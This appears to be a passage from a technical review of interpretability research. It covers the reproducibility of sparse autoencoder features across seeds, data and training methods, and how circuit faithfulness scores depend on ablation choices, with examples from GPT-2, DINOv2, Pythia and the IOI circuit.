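Gerasimov and colleagues tested the shared-subspace explanation directly, using their 96 SAEs for GPT-2 small. These were TopK SAEs for layer 7, each with 16,384 features, k = 64 and 1 billion training tokens. The researchers picked one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. If $X_i$ is that count for feature $i$, its estimated reappearance probability is

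$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

A feature with a match in 76 of the other runs scores 0.8. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, and the researchers compared features at these two extremes, calling those that scored at least 0.95 stable and those that scored at most 0.05 unstable. In their comparison of designs, 52 per cent of the features in these SAEs were stable, 10 per cent were unstable, and 38 per cent were in between.

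Unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. A language model's descriptions of unstable features included "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while a typical description of a stable feature was "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable and unstable features apart from the descriptions alone, with 88 per cent accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

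Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the features matter by setting some of them to zero and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. At the average firing rates, this removes about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group as from the stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

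The researchers then measured the effective rank of each group of directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions the group occupies, allowing for some dimensions being used more than others. For equal-sized sets, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (0.59 to 0.65), depending on the cut-off, while the stable features had an effective rank of about 620 (about 0.80).

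Although individual unstable features changed between seeds, their directions lay largely in the same subspace. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one SAE accounted for the unstable directions in other SAEs nearly as well as for those in the same SAE. A classifier trained to identify unstable features from their directions in one run also worked almost as well on other runs.

Still, 450 dimensions is far more than the two of a plane. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 59 per cent of the squared length of any direction in the model, so some transfer between runs would happen by chance. The classifier is better evidence because it has to separate unstable features from the rest of the dictionary.

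Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this more cleanly with an artificial dataset. They created 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, and built each activation by adding eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 directions outside the plane almost perfectly in every run. The features for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane better than chance. The spark condition fails in this plane, so the result agrees with the theory. It shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

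### Does a match do the same thing?

All of these comparisons use feature directions. Two features can point the same way but fire on different inputs, so removing them would affect the model differently. Li (2026) tests for this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each one, much as a language model does for tokens.

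Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty in each setting and paired their features by the Hungarian algorithm. He removed a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. He then did the same with the feature's match from another SAE, giving a change $\delta'$, and computed the error over a set of images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

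A pair passes this output test if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Each setting had 2,560 pairs. Li called a pair strong if the cosines of its encoder and decoder directions were both above 0.7.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Strong pairs | Strong pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
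| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,301 | 80% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |

Almost no pairs passed unless they were strong. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so a pass is very unlikely to be due to chance. But between 11 and 41 per cent of strong pairs failed, even though they would count as reproduced under the usual threshold.

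The reason is mostly visible at the layer where Li removed the feature. If $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the features' strengths agree across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths, then the error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

If two features always fire together, so that $\rho$ is 1, a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. Getting below the limit requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Li found that this formula correctly predicted the result of the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in three of the settings. A threshold of 0.7 may be suitable for checking whether two runs found related directions, but it is too low for assuming that an intervention on one feature will work with its match.

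In DINOv2, the share of passing pairs rose from 12 per cent at layer 6 to 41 per cent at layer 11 with the same dictionary size. Li developed the test on the layer 11 setting. The lower score at layer 6 is probably not mainly due to edits there passing through more of the model, since the formula predicts most of the failures without running the later layers. The layer 6 SAEs were also barely sparse, averaging 552 active features per patch. All of these SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, about a million patches for DINOv2, so the percentages may not carry over to large language-model SAEs.

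Li also checked whether several features in the second SAE could together replace a single feature from the first. If a feature had split into parts, combining up to eight of them should have reproduced its effect. This hardly helped. In the smaller DINOv2 dictionary, the number of passing pairs rose from 1,790 to 1,795. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least where the second SAE contains the parts but not the whole feature.

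The result is less informative about rotated axes. In the example with the plane, removing A's horizontal feature leaves the vertical part of the activation intact. No weighting of B's two diagonal features does this for every activation in the plane. A researcher who wants an intervention that works in both SAEs has to remove the whole plane.

### Can researchers ignore the unstable features?

The masking test suggests that unstable features contribute little to what GPT-2 does, but Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched features had accurate descriptions, such as the one for definite articles in legal language. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers classify features differently. Paulo and Belrose called a feature unmatched if it failed a strict comparison between two runs, and more than half of their features did. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features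 are the 10 per cent that almost never reappear in other runs. Many of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched features may be more like the 38 per cent with intermediate stability, which the masking test left out.

An accurate description also doesn't prove that the model uses a feature. SAEs trained on a network with random weights can produce features that score well. The legal-language feature may match a real pattern in the text but have little effect on the model's predictions.

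But the masking test measures average damage over ordinary web text, and removing a feature that fires on one token in 500 can't change that average much. The result is reassuring enough if the goal is to summarise most of a layer's activity, but not if the goal is to find a rare concept such as deceit, because the feature for it could matter a great deal on the few inputs where it fires. Checking this would require removing each feature and measuring the damage only on those inputs.

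Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Later evidence mostly supports this conclusion, although about half of the dictionary in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting reappeared in nearly every run. For the remaining features, it may be better to report a group of features, or the subspace they span, than a single direction.

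## How do training data and training method change which features come back?

### Web text, chat text and the refusal direction

An SAE can only learn features for things that occur in its training text. In a 2024 interim report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and co-authors described a case where this mattered. They studied the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. This is a single direction in the activations that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusing requests. If an SAE's features are the concepts the model uses, a few of them should add up to this direction.

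In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and co-authors tested whether SAE features could rebuild a chat model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that controls whether it refuses a request. In SAEs trained on web text, no small, interpretable set of features rebuilt it. The feature most closely related to refusal was too coarse and steered the model less well than the refusal direction itself. These SAEs either lacked the concept or spread it across many features. An SAE trained on chat data for the same model rebuilt the direction better and contained refusal features that were more useful for steering.

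Training SAEs with more seeds would probably not have exposed the problem, because they would all have been trained on the same web text, which contains few refusals. Their features could have matched across seeds even if every SAE lacked the relevant one.

### How much data is enough?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead of the kind. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, the largest being Qwen3-8B. The reference runs used 500 million activations, and the smaller runs used a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the activation stream. They scored every SAE on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, and used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match its features to those of the reference run.

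Reconstruction levelled off early. One ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B preserved 99.3 per cent of the model's next-token performance after 5 million activations and 99.5 per cent after 25 million, the same as after 500 million. This was an undemanding test because the SAE had about 1,300 features active on a typical token. Other scores, such as how well a description predicts when a feature fires, varied with no clear trend, and some small runs did better than the reference.

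The features themselves kept getting closer to the reference. These are the results for two designs on Gemma 2 2B:

| Activations | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strictly shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

"Strictly shared" features meet Paulo and Belrose's full rule, while "same partner" features only have to meet the rule without its cosine threshold of 0.7. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activations can perform about as well as the reference on many tests even though less than a third of its features are strictly shared, so good test scores don't show that the features would come back.

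Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data must lead to the same dictionary if the small and large runs have the same objective, their average losses approach the same limit, training finds an optimal solution, and all optimal solutions contain the same features. More data helps meet the second condition but can't ensure the last, which fails whenever several dictionaries fit the activations equally well.

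The percentages in the table may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three examples of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues give, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With tens of thousands of features and independent starting weights, that would almost never happen, so the runs probably started from the same weights. A second run on 500 million activations with a new seed would show how much agreement to expect at full scale.

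It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once. These statements are hard to reconcile because, with their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000.

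The choice of training activations also affects an SAE's features. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations on Gemma, it selected vectors 29 per cent longer on average than those in the full stream. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well than SAEs trained on random samples, but their features had better descriptions in 79 per cent of comparisons.

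### Text from the model itself

Text from outside sources may include material unlike anything the language model would write. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho and colleagues instead trained TopK SAEs on text that the model generated freely, given only the marker that begins a text. They measured the share of features that SAEs from two seeds had in common, and did the same for SAEs trained on other datasets. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the result as improved stability across seeds.

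The method might make SAEs less useful for auditing. A model generating text without a prompt mostly produces the kinds of text it assigns the highest probability, so harmful requests and other rare inputs may hardly appear. The SAEs could then have more features in common but miss the ones an auditor is looking for, as the web-text SAEs missed refusal.

### Penalising large weights

The remaining proposals change the training method. Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the SAE's own weights:

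$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\right)$$

This penalty differs from the older L1 penalty, which acts on the feature strengths. When training holds every decoder direction at length 1, the decoder term is constant, so the weight penalty affects only the encoder. It probably works by shrinking every encoder row a little at each step, while reconstruction rebuilds only the rows of features that the SAE uses. A rarely used feature then gets weaker, enters the top k less often, and eventually stops activating.

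On TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the fraction of live features strictly shared across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But it also killed about 90 per cent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features alive at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the fraction did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones. They did not train one, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the penalty helps in any way other than by shrinking the dictionary.

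They also tested whether the surviving features were better for steering, that is, adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the generated text towards its concept. The success rate was 6.3 per cent for the ordinary SAE and 13.0 per cent for the penalised SAE. However, they steered only with features that had a valid description, which included all 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0 per cent.

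### Ordering the features

Wang and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from the IOI circuit paper) give the features a fixed order. Gerasimov and colleagues say the method requires the first feature alone to reconstruct the activation, then the first two together, and so on. They report that this improves consistency.

Requiring the first feature to reconstruct as much as possible by itself may help by ruling out alternative bases. The resulting order of the features doesn't itself help, since matching already accounts for order. Training an ordinary TopK SAE doesn't favor one pair of axes over another for the same plane. With the extra requirement, the first feature aligns with one axis if most activations in the plane lie near it, but the choice of axes remains ambiguous if the activations are spread evenly.

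A weaker form of ordering doesn't reliably make features more consistent. Matryoshka SAEs order only a few nested groups of features, and in Song and colleagues' comparison they were less consistent than plain BatchTopK SAEs on both models. Ordering can also make the full dictionary worse, because the early features must form a good short dictionary on their own, even if a different set would work better in the full one.

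### Combining several runs

Gadgil and colleagues (2025) combine SAEs from different runs instead of trying to make each run return the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues describe two versions, bagging and boosting. Bagging trains SAEs from different starting weights and pools their features. Boosting, in general, trains models one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. An ensemble is more likely than a single run to contain any given feature. But bagging eight SAEs produces a dictionary eight times as large as one SAE's, with many near-duplicates, and the combined list doesn't show which features are reliable.

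Gerasimov and colleagues extended the idea by building a new SAE of ordinary size. They pooled the features of several runs, removed any feature whose cosine with one already in the pool was at least 0.7, and estimated how likely each remaining feature was to reappear. They then filled a dictionary of 16,384 features with those most likely to reappear and trained it briefly. For comparison, they built other dictionaries from the features least likely to reappear and from a random selection.

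After training, the SAE built from the most probable features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. The one built from the least probable features did much worse, and the one built from randomly selected features fell in between. The main drawback is having to train the source SAEs, although a modest number was enough for stable features to dominate the new dictionary.

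This SAE is highly stable partly because Gerasimov and colleagues chose its features for recurring across runs. A more informative test would build two such SAEs from separate sets of runs and compare them. Further training also moved some features towards directions with a lower reappearance probability, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Selecting for recurrence also removes rare features that only some runs find.

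### Anchoring features to the data

The largest reported gain in stability comes from Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*. They found the usual instability in vision models. For example, an important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. To address this, they build every feature direction from real activations.

They first group the activations with k-means, a standard clustering method, and keep the centre of each cluster. If $C$ is the matrix of cluster centres, the dictionary is

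$$D = WC$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every feature is thus a weighted average of cluster centres. With centres at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), a feature can be (1, 1), the midpoint of the first two, but it can't be (−1, 0), which lies outside the triangle they form. An ordinary SAE could use that direction. The region that such averages can reach is called the convex hull.

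A strict version of this rule can harm reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues also allow each feature a small deviation $\Lambda$:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta$$

On DINOv2, with a dictionary of 2,000 features, this relaxed archetypal SAE had a stability score of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The score is essentially the same measure as PW-MCC. The two designs explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3 and 89.5 per cent.

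### Did the runs ever differ?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this comparison was unfair. In the published method, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so feature $i$ starts at cluster centre $i$, and all runs share the same centres. Before training, their decoders are therefore identical and the stability score is exactly 1, whereas the TopK SAEs start from different random directions. The archetypal runs do differ in their encoder weights and data order, but the score uses only the decoder.

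Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs start out different and become more similar as they train. Only stabilisation shows that the data lead different runs to the same features.

In a test on Pythia 160M, the archetypal SAEs started with random values of $W$ and $\Lambda$. The mean cosine similarity between each feature and its best match in the other run rose from about 0.12 at the start to 0.65 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.83. The archetypal runs therefore converged, but more slowly than the TopK design they were supposed to improve on.

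In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung tested the starting point without the constraint. They trained an ordinary TopK SAE whose decoder started at the cluster centres but was free to move away from them. The table gives the mean cosine between runs after one-to-one matching (they report 1 minus this value, as a distance) and the share of variance explained.

| SAE | DINOv2, mean cosine | DINOv2, variance explained | Pythia 160M, mean cosine | Pythia 160M, variance explained |
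|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

The shared start alone gave more agreement and better reconstruction than the full archetypal method. Brzozowski and Chung also removed the constraint from an archetypal SAE and got identical numbers, but this isn't additional evidence because, as they explain, the two models do the same computation.

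Their other objection is that if all the activations share a large offset from zero, directions built from them will have a high cosine whatever they represent. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation, the mean cosine between pairs of DINOv2 cluster centres fell from 0.30 to about zero.

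Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove such an offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, though the published results may have come from different code. One of those results fits the objection. Stable rank, a rough measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, was 5.9 for the archetypal SAE and 142 for TopK. For directions of length 1, these values imply a typical cosine of about 0.41 between an archetypal feature and one direction that they all share, against 0.08 for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret the low rank as useful structure, but a common offset would also produce it.

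The critique also has limits. Brzozowski and Chung ran the random-start test only on a language model, although Fel and colleagues made their claim about vision models. The critique's DINOv2 experiment used images from a single class, rabbits, while Fel and colleagues trained on about 1.28 million ImageNet images. The random-start test used 4,096 cluster centres, compared with 32,000 in the original work. Fewer centres leave the features less room to move, which might slow convergence. Brzozowski and Chung did not tune the settings, and they acknowledge that longer training could change the order of the results. They also have a competing method, which constrains the encoder and decoder together.

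The centres used in archetypal SAEs depend on the data sample and on the random start of k-means, but Brzozowski and Chung kept them fixed even in their random-start runs. Their experiments therefore don't show how much a new set of centres would change the features. A defender of archetypal SAEs could still argue that sharing a good starting point is a legitimate way to get reproducible features, because two laboratories that use the same centres and get the same dictionary can at least compare results. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the critique, and Li, who cites it, does not test it.

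For now, the evidence that the constraint itself makes features reproducible is weak. The simple ablation gave the same result on both models. A similar concern applies to Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed, and to the results of Ghosh and colleagues if their runs shared a starting point.

### Agreement and correct features

A training method can make runs agree without making their features correct. In the extreme case, where every run starts from the same dictionary and training never changes it, the mean cosine is 1 whatever the dictionary contains. Some methods come close to building in the agreement they are meant to test. Jedryszek and Crook describe one, Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs side by side and rewards them for learning similar features. Agreement among those SAEs isn't independent confirmation, although it might still help if real features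 are easier to agree on than accidental ones.

To check whether the features are correct, researchers need data whose true features are known. Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues have run such tests on artificial data, but with standard SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook evaluated their penalty using steering and SAEBench, and Gerasimov and colleagues evaluated the pooled SAE using reconstruction and SAEBench. Neither evaluation includes a complete list of true features.

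Fel and colleagues tested their method against known targets in two ways. The first used image classifiers, whose final layer has one weight vector for each class. The classifier is known to use these directions, so a good dictionary should contain something close to them. With 32,000 features, the average best alignment on three classifiers was between 0.50 and 0.62 for relaxed archetypal SAEs, and between 0.17 and 0.31 for TopK. But with only 512 features and the same δ of 1.0, the archetypal SAE did worse than TopK on one of the three.

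For the second test, they made collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. They ran the collages through a vision model and trained SAEs with exactly one feature per object. They checked whether each object had a feature that could indicate whether it was in the picture. Relaxed archetypal SAEs were right 94 to 96 per cent of the time and TopK SAEs 81 to 83 per cent. If the objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, so the TopK SAEs had learned fairly little.

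These results are better evidence for archetypal SAEs than the stability score, because a shared start can produce a correct answer only if the starting point is itself informative. It may be, since cluster centres are averages of real activations and could already lie near the true directions. K-means alone scored only 77 per cent on the collages, so the centres can't be the whole explanation, but a TopK SAE that started from them might do much better than one with a random start. Brzozowski and Chung did not run their shared-start TopK SAE on either benchmark, and they left open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability.

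## Why does a circuit's faithfulness score depend on how it is tested?

### The test, step by step

Two researchers can test how well the same circuit accounts for the behaviour of the same copy of GPT-2 small and get very different scores. The seed and training data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how they ran the test.

To test the IOI circuit, the researcher starts with a normal, or clean, prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". She also writes corrupt prompts, which keep the sentence structure but remove the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so no name occurs twice. She runs the model on the corrupt prompts and stores its activations. Then she runs it on the clean prompt, leaves the circuit's 26 heads alone,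 and replaces every other head's output with a value computed from the stored activations.

To compare the result with the intact model, she looks at the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Let $d_{\text{full}}$ be the intact model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ the same difference after the ablation. The logit difference recovered, as a percentage, is

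$$100 \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}$$

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit recovers 75 per cent of the difference. A faithfulness score above 100 per cent means the circuit scores "Mary" further above "John" than the full model does, and a faithfulness score below zero means it scores "John" above "Mary".

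Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define the ablation, not counting the choice of how to score the output. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose one number in a head's output is 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Later layers might use the average, 10, as a sign that a name comes next, and the difference from that average, +1 or −1, as a sign of which name.

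- Zero ablation replaces the number with 0. This removes both pieces of information.
- Mean ablation replaces it with 10. Later layers still learn that a name is due, but not which one.
- Resample ablation copies the number from another prompt. Later layers again learn that a name is due, but they may also receive evidence for the wrong name.
- Noise ablation adds random numbers, usually to the vectors that represent the input words, and takes the activations that result. It blurs the information, and how much survives depends on the amount of noise.

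Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or leaves it with a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

The second effect can be large, as tests of a proposed circuit in Pythia 2.8B show. The circuit is for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they resampled activations from prompts about players of other sports, it was never right, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero under resampling. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed it, because they were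 trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component the task needs.

Zeros and noise can also push activations far outside their normal range. Zhang and Nanda's 2024 study of activation patching, another name for resample ablation, compared resampling with noise. Li and Janson cite it among the studies that recommend resampling from a closely matched prompt. This at least uses a value that the component really produces, whereas the head in the example above never outputs 10.

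### Where to ablate, and in which direction

Ablating a node changes what a component sends to every later component, while ablating an edge changes only what it sends to one of them. A head might belong in a circuit because of its effect on the name mover heads, even if its effect on other heads is irrelevant, and only edge ablation can separate these effects.

A circuit may also specify token positions. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", so a researcher can keep them at that position and ablate them at all others, or ignore positions and either keep or ablate each head at every position.

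The test described so far destroys a signal by starting from a clean prompt and overwriting everything outside the circuit. A restoring test starts from a corrupt prompt, copies in the circuit's clean activations, and checks whether this restores "Mary" as the answer. The tests differ because the clean activations in the restoring test also affect components outside the circuit, which can then help produce the answer, while in the destroying test those components stay overwritten.

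The direction matters even more when researchers score individual components. If either of two heads can supply the right name, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. If the answer requires both heads, removing either one eliminates it, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers can hide the importance of the main name movers because they take over when the main heads fail. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that corrupting the main name movers reduced the logit difference by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. They then averaged over tests that also held various later components at their normal values, which stops those components from compensating. The main name movers then had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

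### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference. They tested it by ablating nodes at specific token positions, using mean values over the three-name prompts, although they had described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100 per cent when the ablations were specific to token positions. Ablating edges removes more than ablating nodes because it also cuts unlisted connections between the circuit's own heads. The higher score suggests that some of those connections normally reduce the logit difference.

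Ignoring token positions consistently lowered the scores. Resampling instead of using means also consistently lowered them, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. If Wang and colleagues had started with one of those combinations, they would presumably have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have ended up with different edges.

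Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template. The two findings are consistent, because resampling amounts to taking a mean over a single prompt. An average over a few prompts still reflects the particular names in them, while a larger sample averages those names out. If this explains the results, the scores partly reflect sampling error in the replacement values, not just properties of the circuit.

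The order of the names also affected faithfulness. With A for the right answer and B for the other name, prompts that begin "When Mary and John" have the pattern ABBA, and those that begin "When John and Mary" have the pattern BABA. Faithfulness was systematically higher for BABA, so the overall score depends on the proportion of each pattern in the dataset. The difference agrees with the SAE-based work on the same task, which traced partly different mechanisms for the two orders.

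Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit that a four-layer model uses to complete the documentation of Python functions. Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered the circuit, had tested it by resampling nodes. Under edge ablation, it scored much higher with mean ablation than with resampling, so it could have looked more or less convincing than Heimersheim and Janiak reported. When the test kept the circuit only at its specified token positions, scores were low, which suggests that the model does important computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

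### Averaging over prompts

Even after fixing the ablation, a researcher has to combine many prompts into one number. Take two prompts on which the intact model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average circuit difference by the average model difference gives

$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = 89\%$$

Computing a percentage for each prompt first, and then averaging, gives

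$$\frac{75\% + 200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

Averaging the percentages gives heavy weight to prompts on which the model barely preferred either name. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000 per cent. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's average difference by the model's average difference. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages made the IOI scores substantially higher.

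The ratio of averages is more stable, but it can hide that the circuit was wrong on both prompts, too weak on one and too strong on the other. Such errors occur in the IOI circuit, where scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The outliers probably come mostly from dividing by small numbers. The wide middle range is more worrying, because it means that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

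### Does the ablation define the circuit?

None of these experiments has a known right answer. Miller and colleagues got one by using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, the network's algorithm is known exactly.

One of these programs reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The compiled model has an edge from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses that edge only to get each letter's position.

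Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation deletes the position information and the program fails, so the edge has to stay in the circuit. Resample ablation copies the activation from another string, but the third letter is in third position in every string, so the position information stays the same and the edge can be removed.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier counted the edge as part of the ground-truth circuit and scored three automatic discovery methods against that circuit. All three methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues removed the edges that aren't needed under resample ablation from the ground-truth circuit and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this program and for another that reverses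 a sequence. The methods had looked worse than they were because the original ground-truth circuit was based on a different ablation from the one they used.

One response is that scores from different ablations don't conflict, because they measure different things. As Miller and colleagues write, "The ablation partly determines the task." Someone who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 expect a name should use zero ablation. Someone who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation. The choice of corrupt prompts also affects the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that when one name is replaced with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

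This is a good defence of the Tracr result, but accepting it means that a statement such as "these 26 heads implement indirect object identification" is incomplete unless it names the ablation and the corrupt prompts. It also means that scores from studies that used different ones are not comparable. The defence covers only choices that reflect a difference in what the researcher wants to know. Using seven prompts per template rather than 70 does not seem to answer a different question about GPT-2, so the score's sensitivity to that number is measurement error. Most of the effect of averaging percentages is also measurement error.

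### The least harmful replacement

Li and Janson argue that for one common question there is a best ablation. If a researcher wants to know how well the model could have done without a component, she should choose the replacement that does the least damage. Optimal ablation sets the component to the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two differ. Gradient descent finds an approximate value.

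No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Since $a^*$ carries no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean does, any extra damage from zero or mean replacement must be due to spoofing.

Most of the measured damage on the IOI task was of this kind. For the median component in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation.

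The ablation method also changed how hand-built circuits compared with the best alternatives Li and Janson could find. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit they found with the same number of edges had a loss 29 per cent lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson argue that this favours optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit is based on a detailed understanding of the model and ought to score well. Their argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is correct, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

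Another difficulty is that optimal ablation fits its constants to the task. These constants can supply any information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that the answer is a name, perhaps better than the model's own components do. A good score therefore shows that the circuit can handle whatever differs between prompts when the fitted constants help it. This is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show how well the circuit works without that help.

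### Benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues took a more practical approach. Their benchmark, MIB, fixes the tasks, the models and the corrupt version of every prompt, so that discovery methods at least face the same test. It covers four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It evaluates every circuit by resampling from the matched corrupt prompt, and defines faithfulness as

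$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

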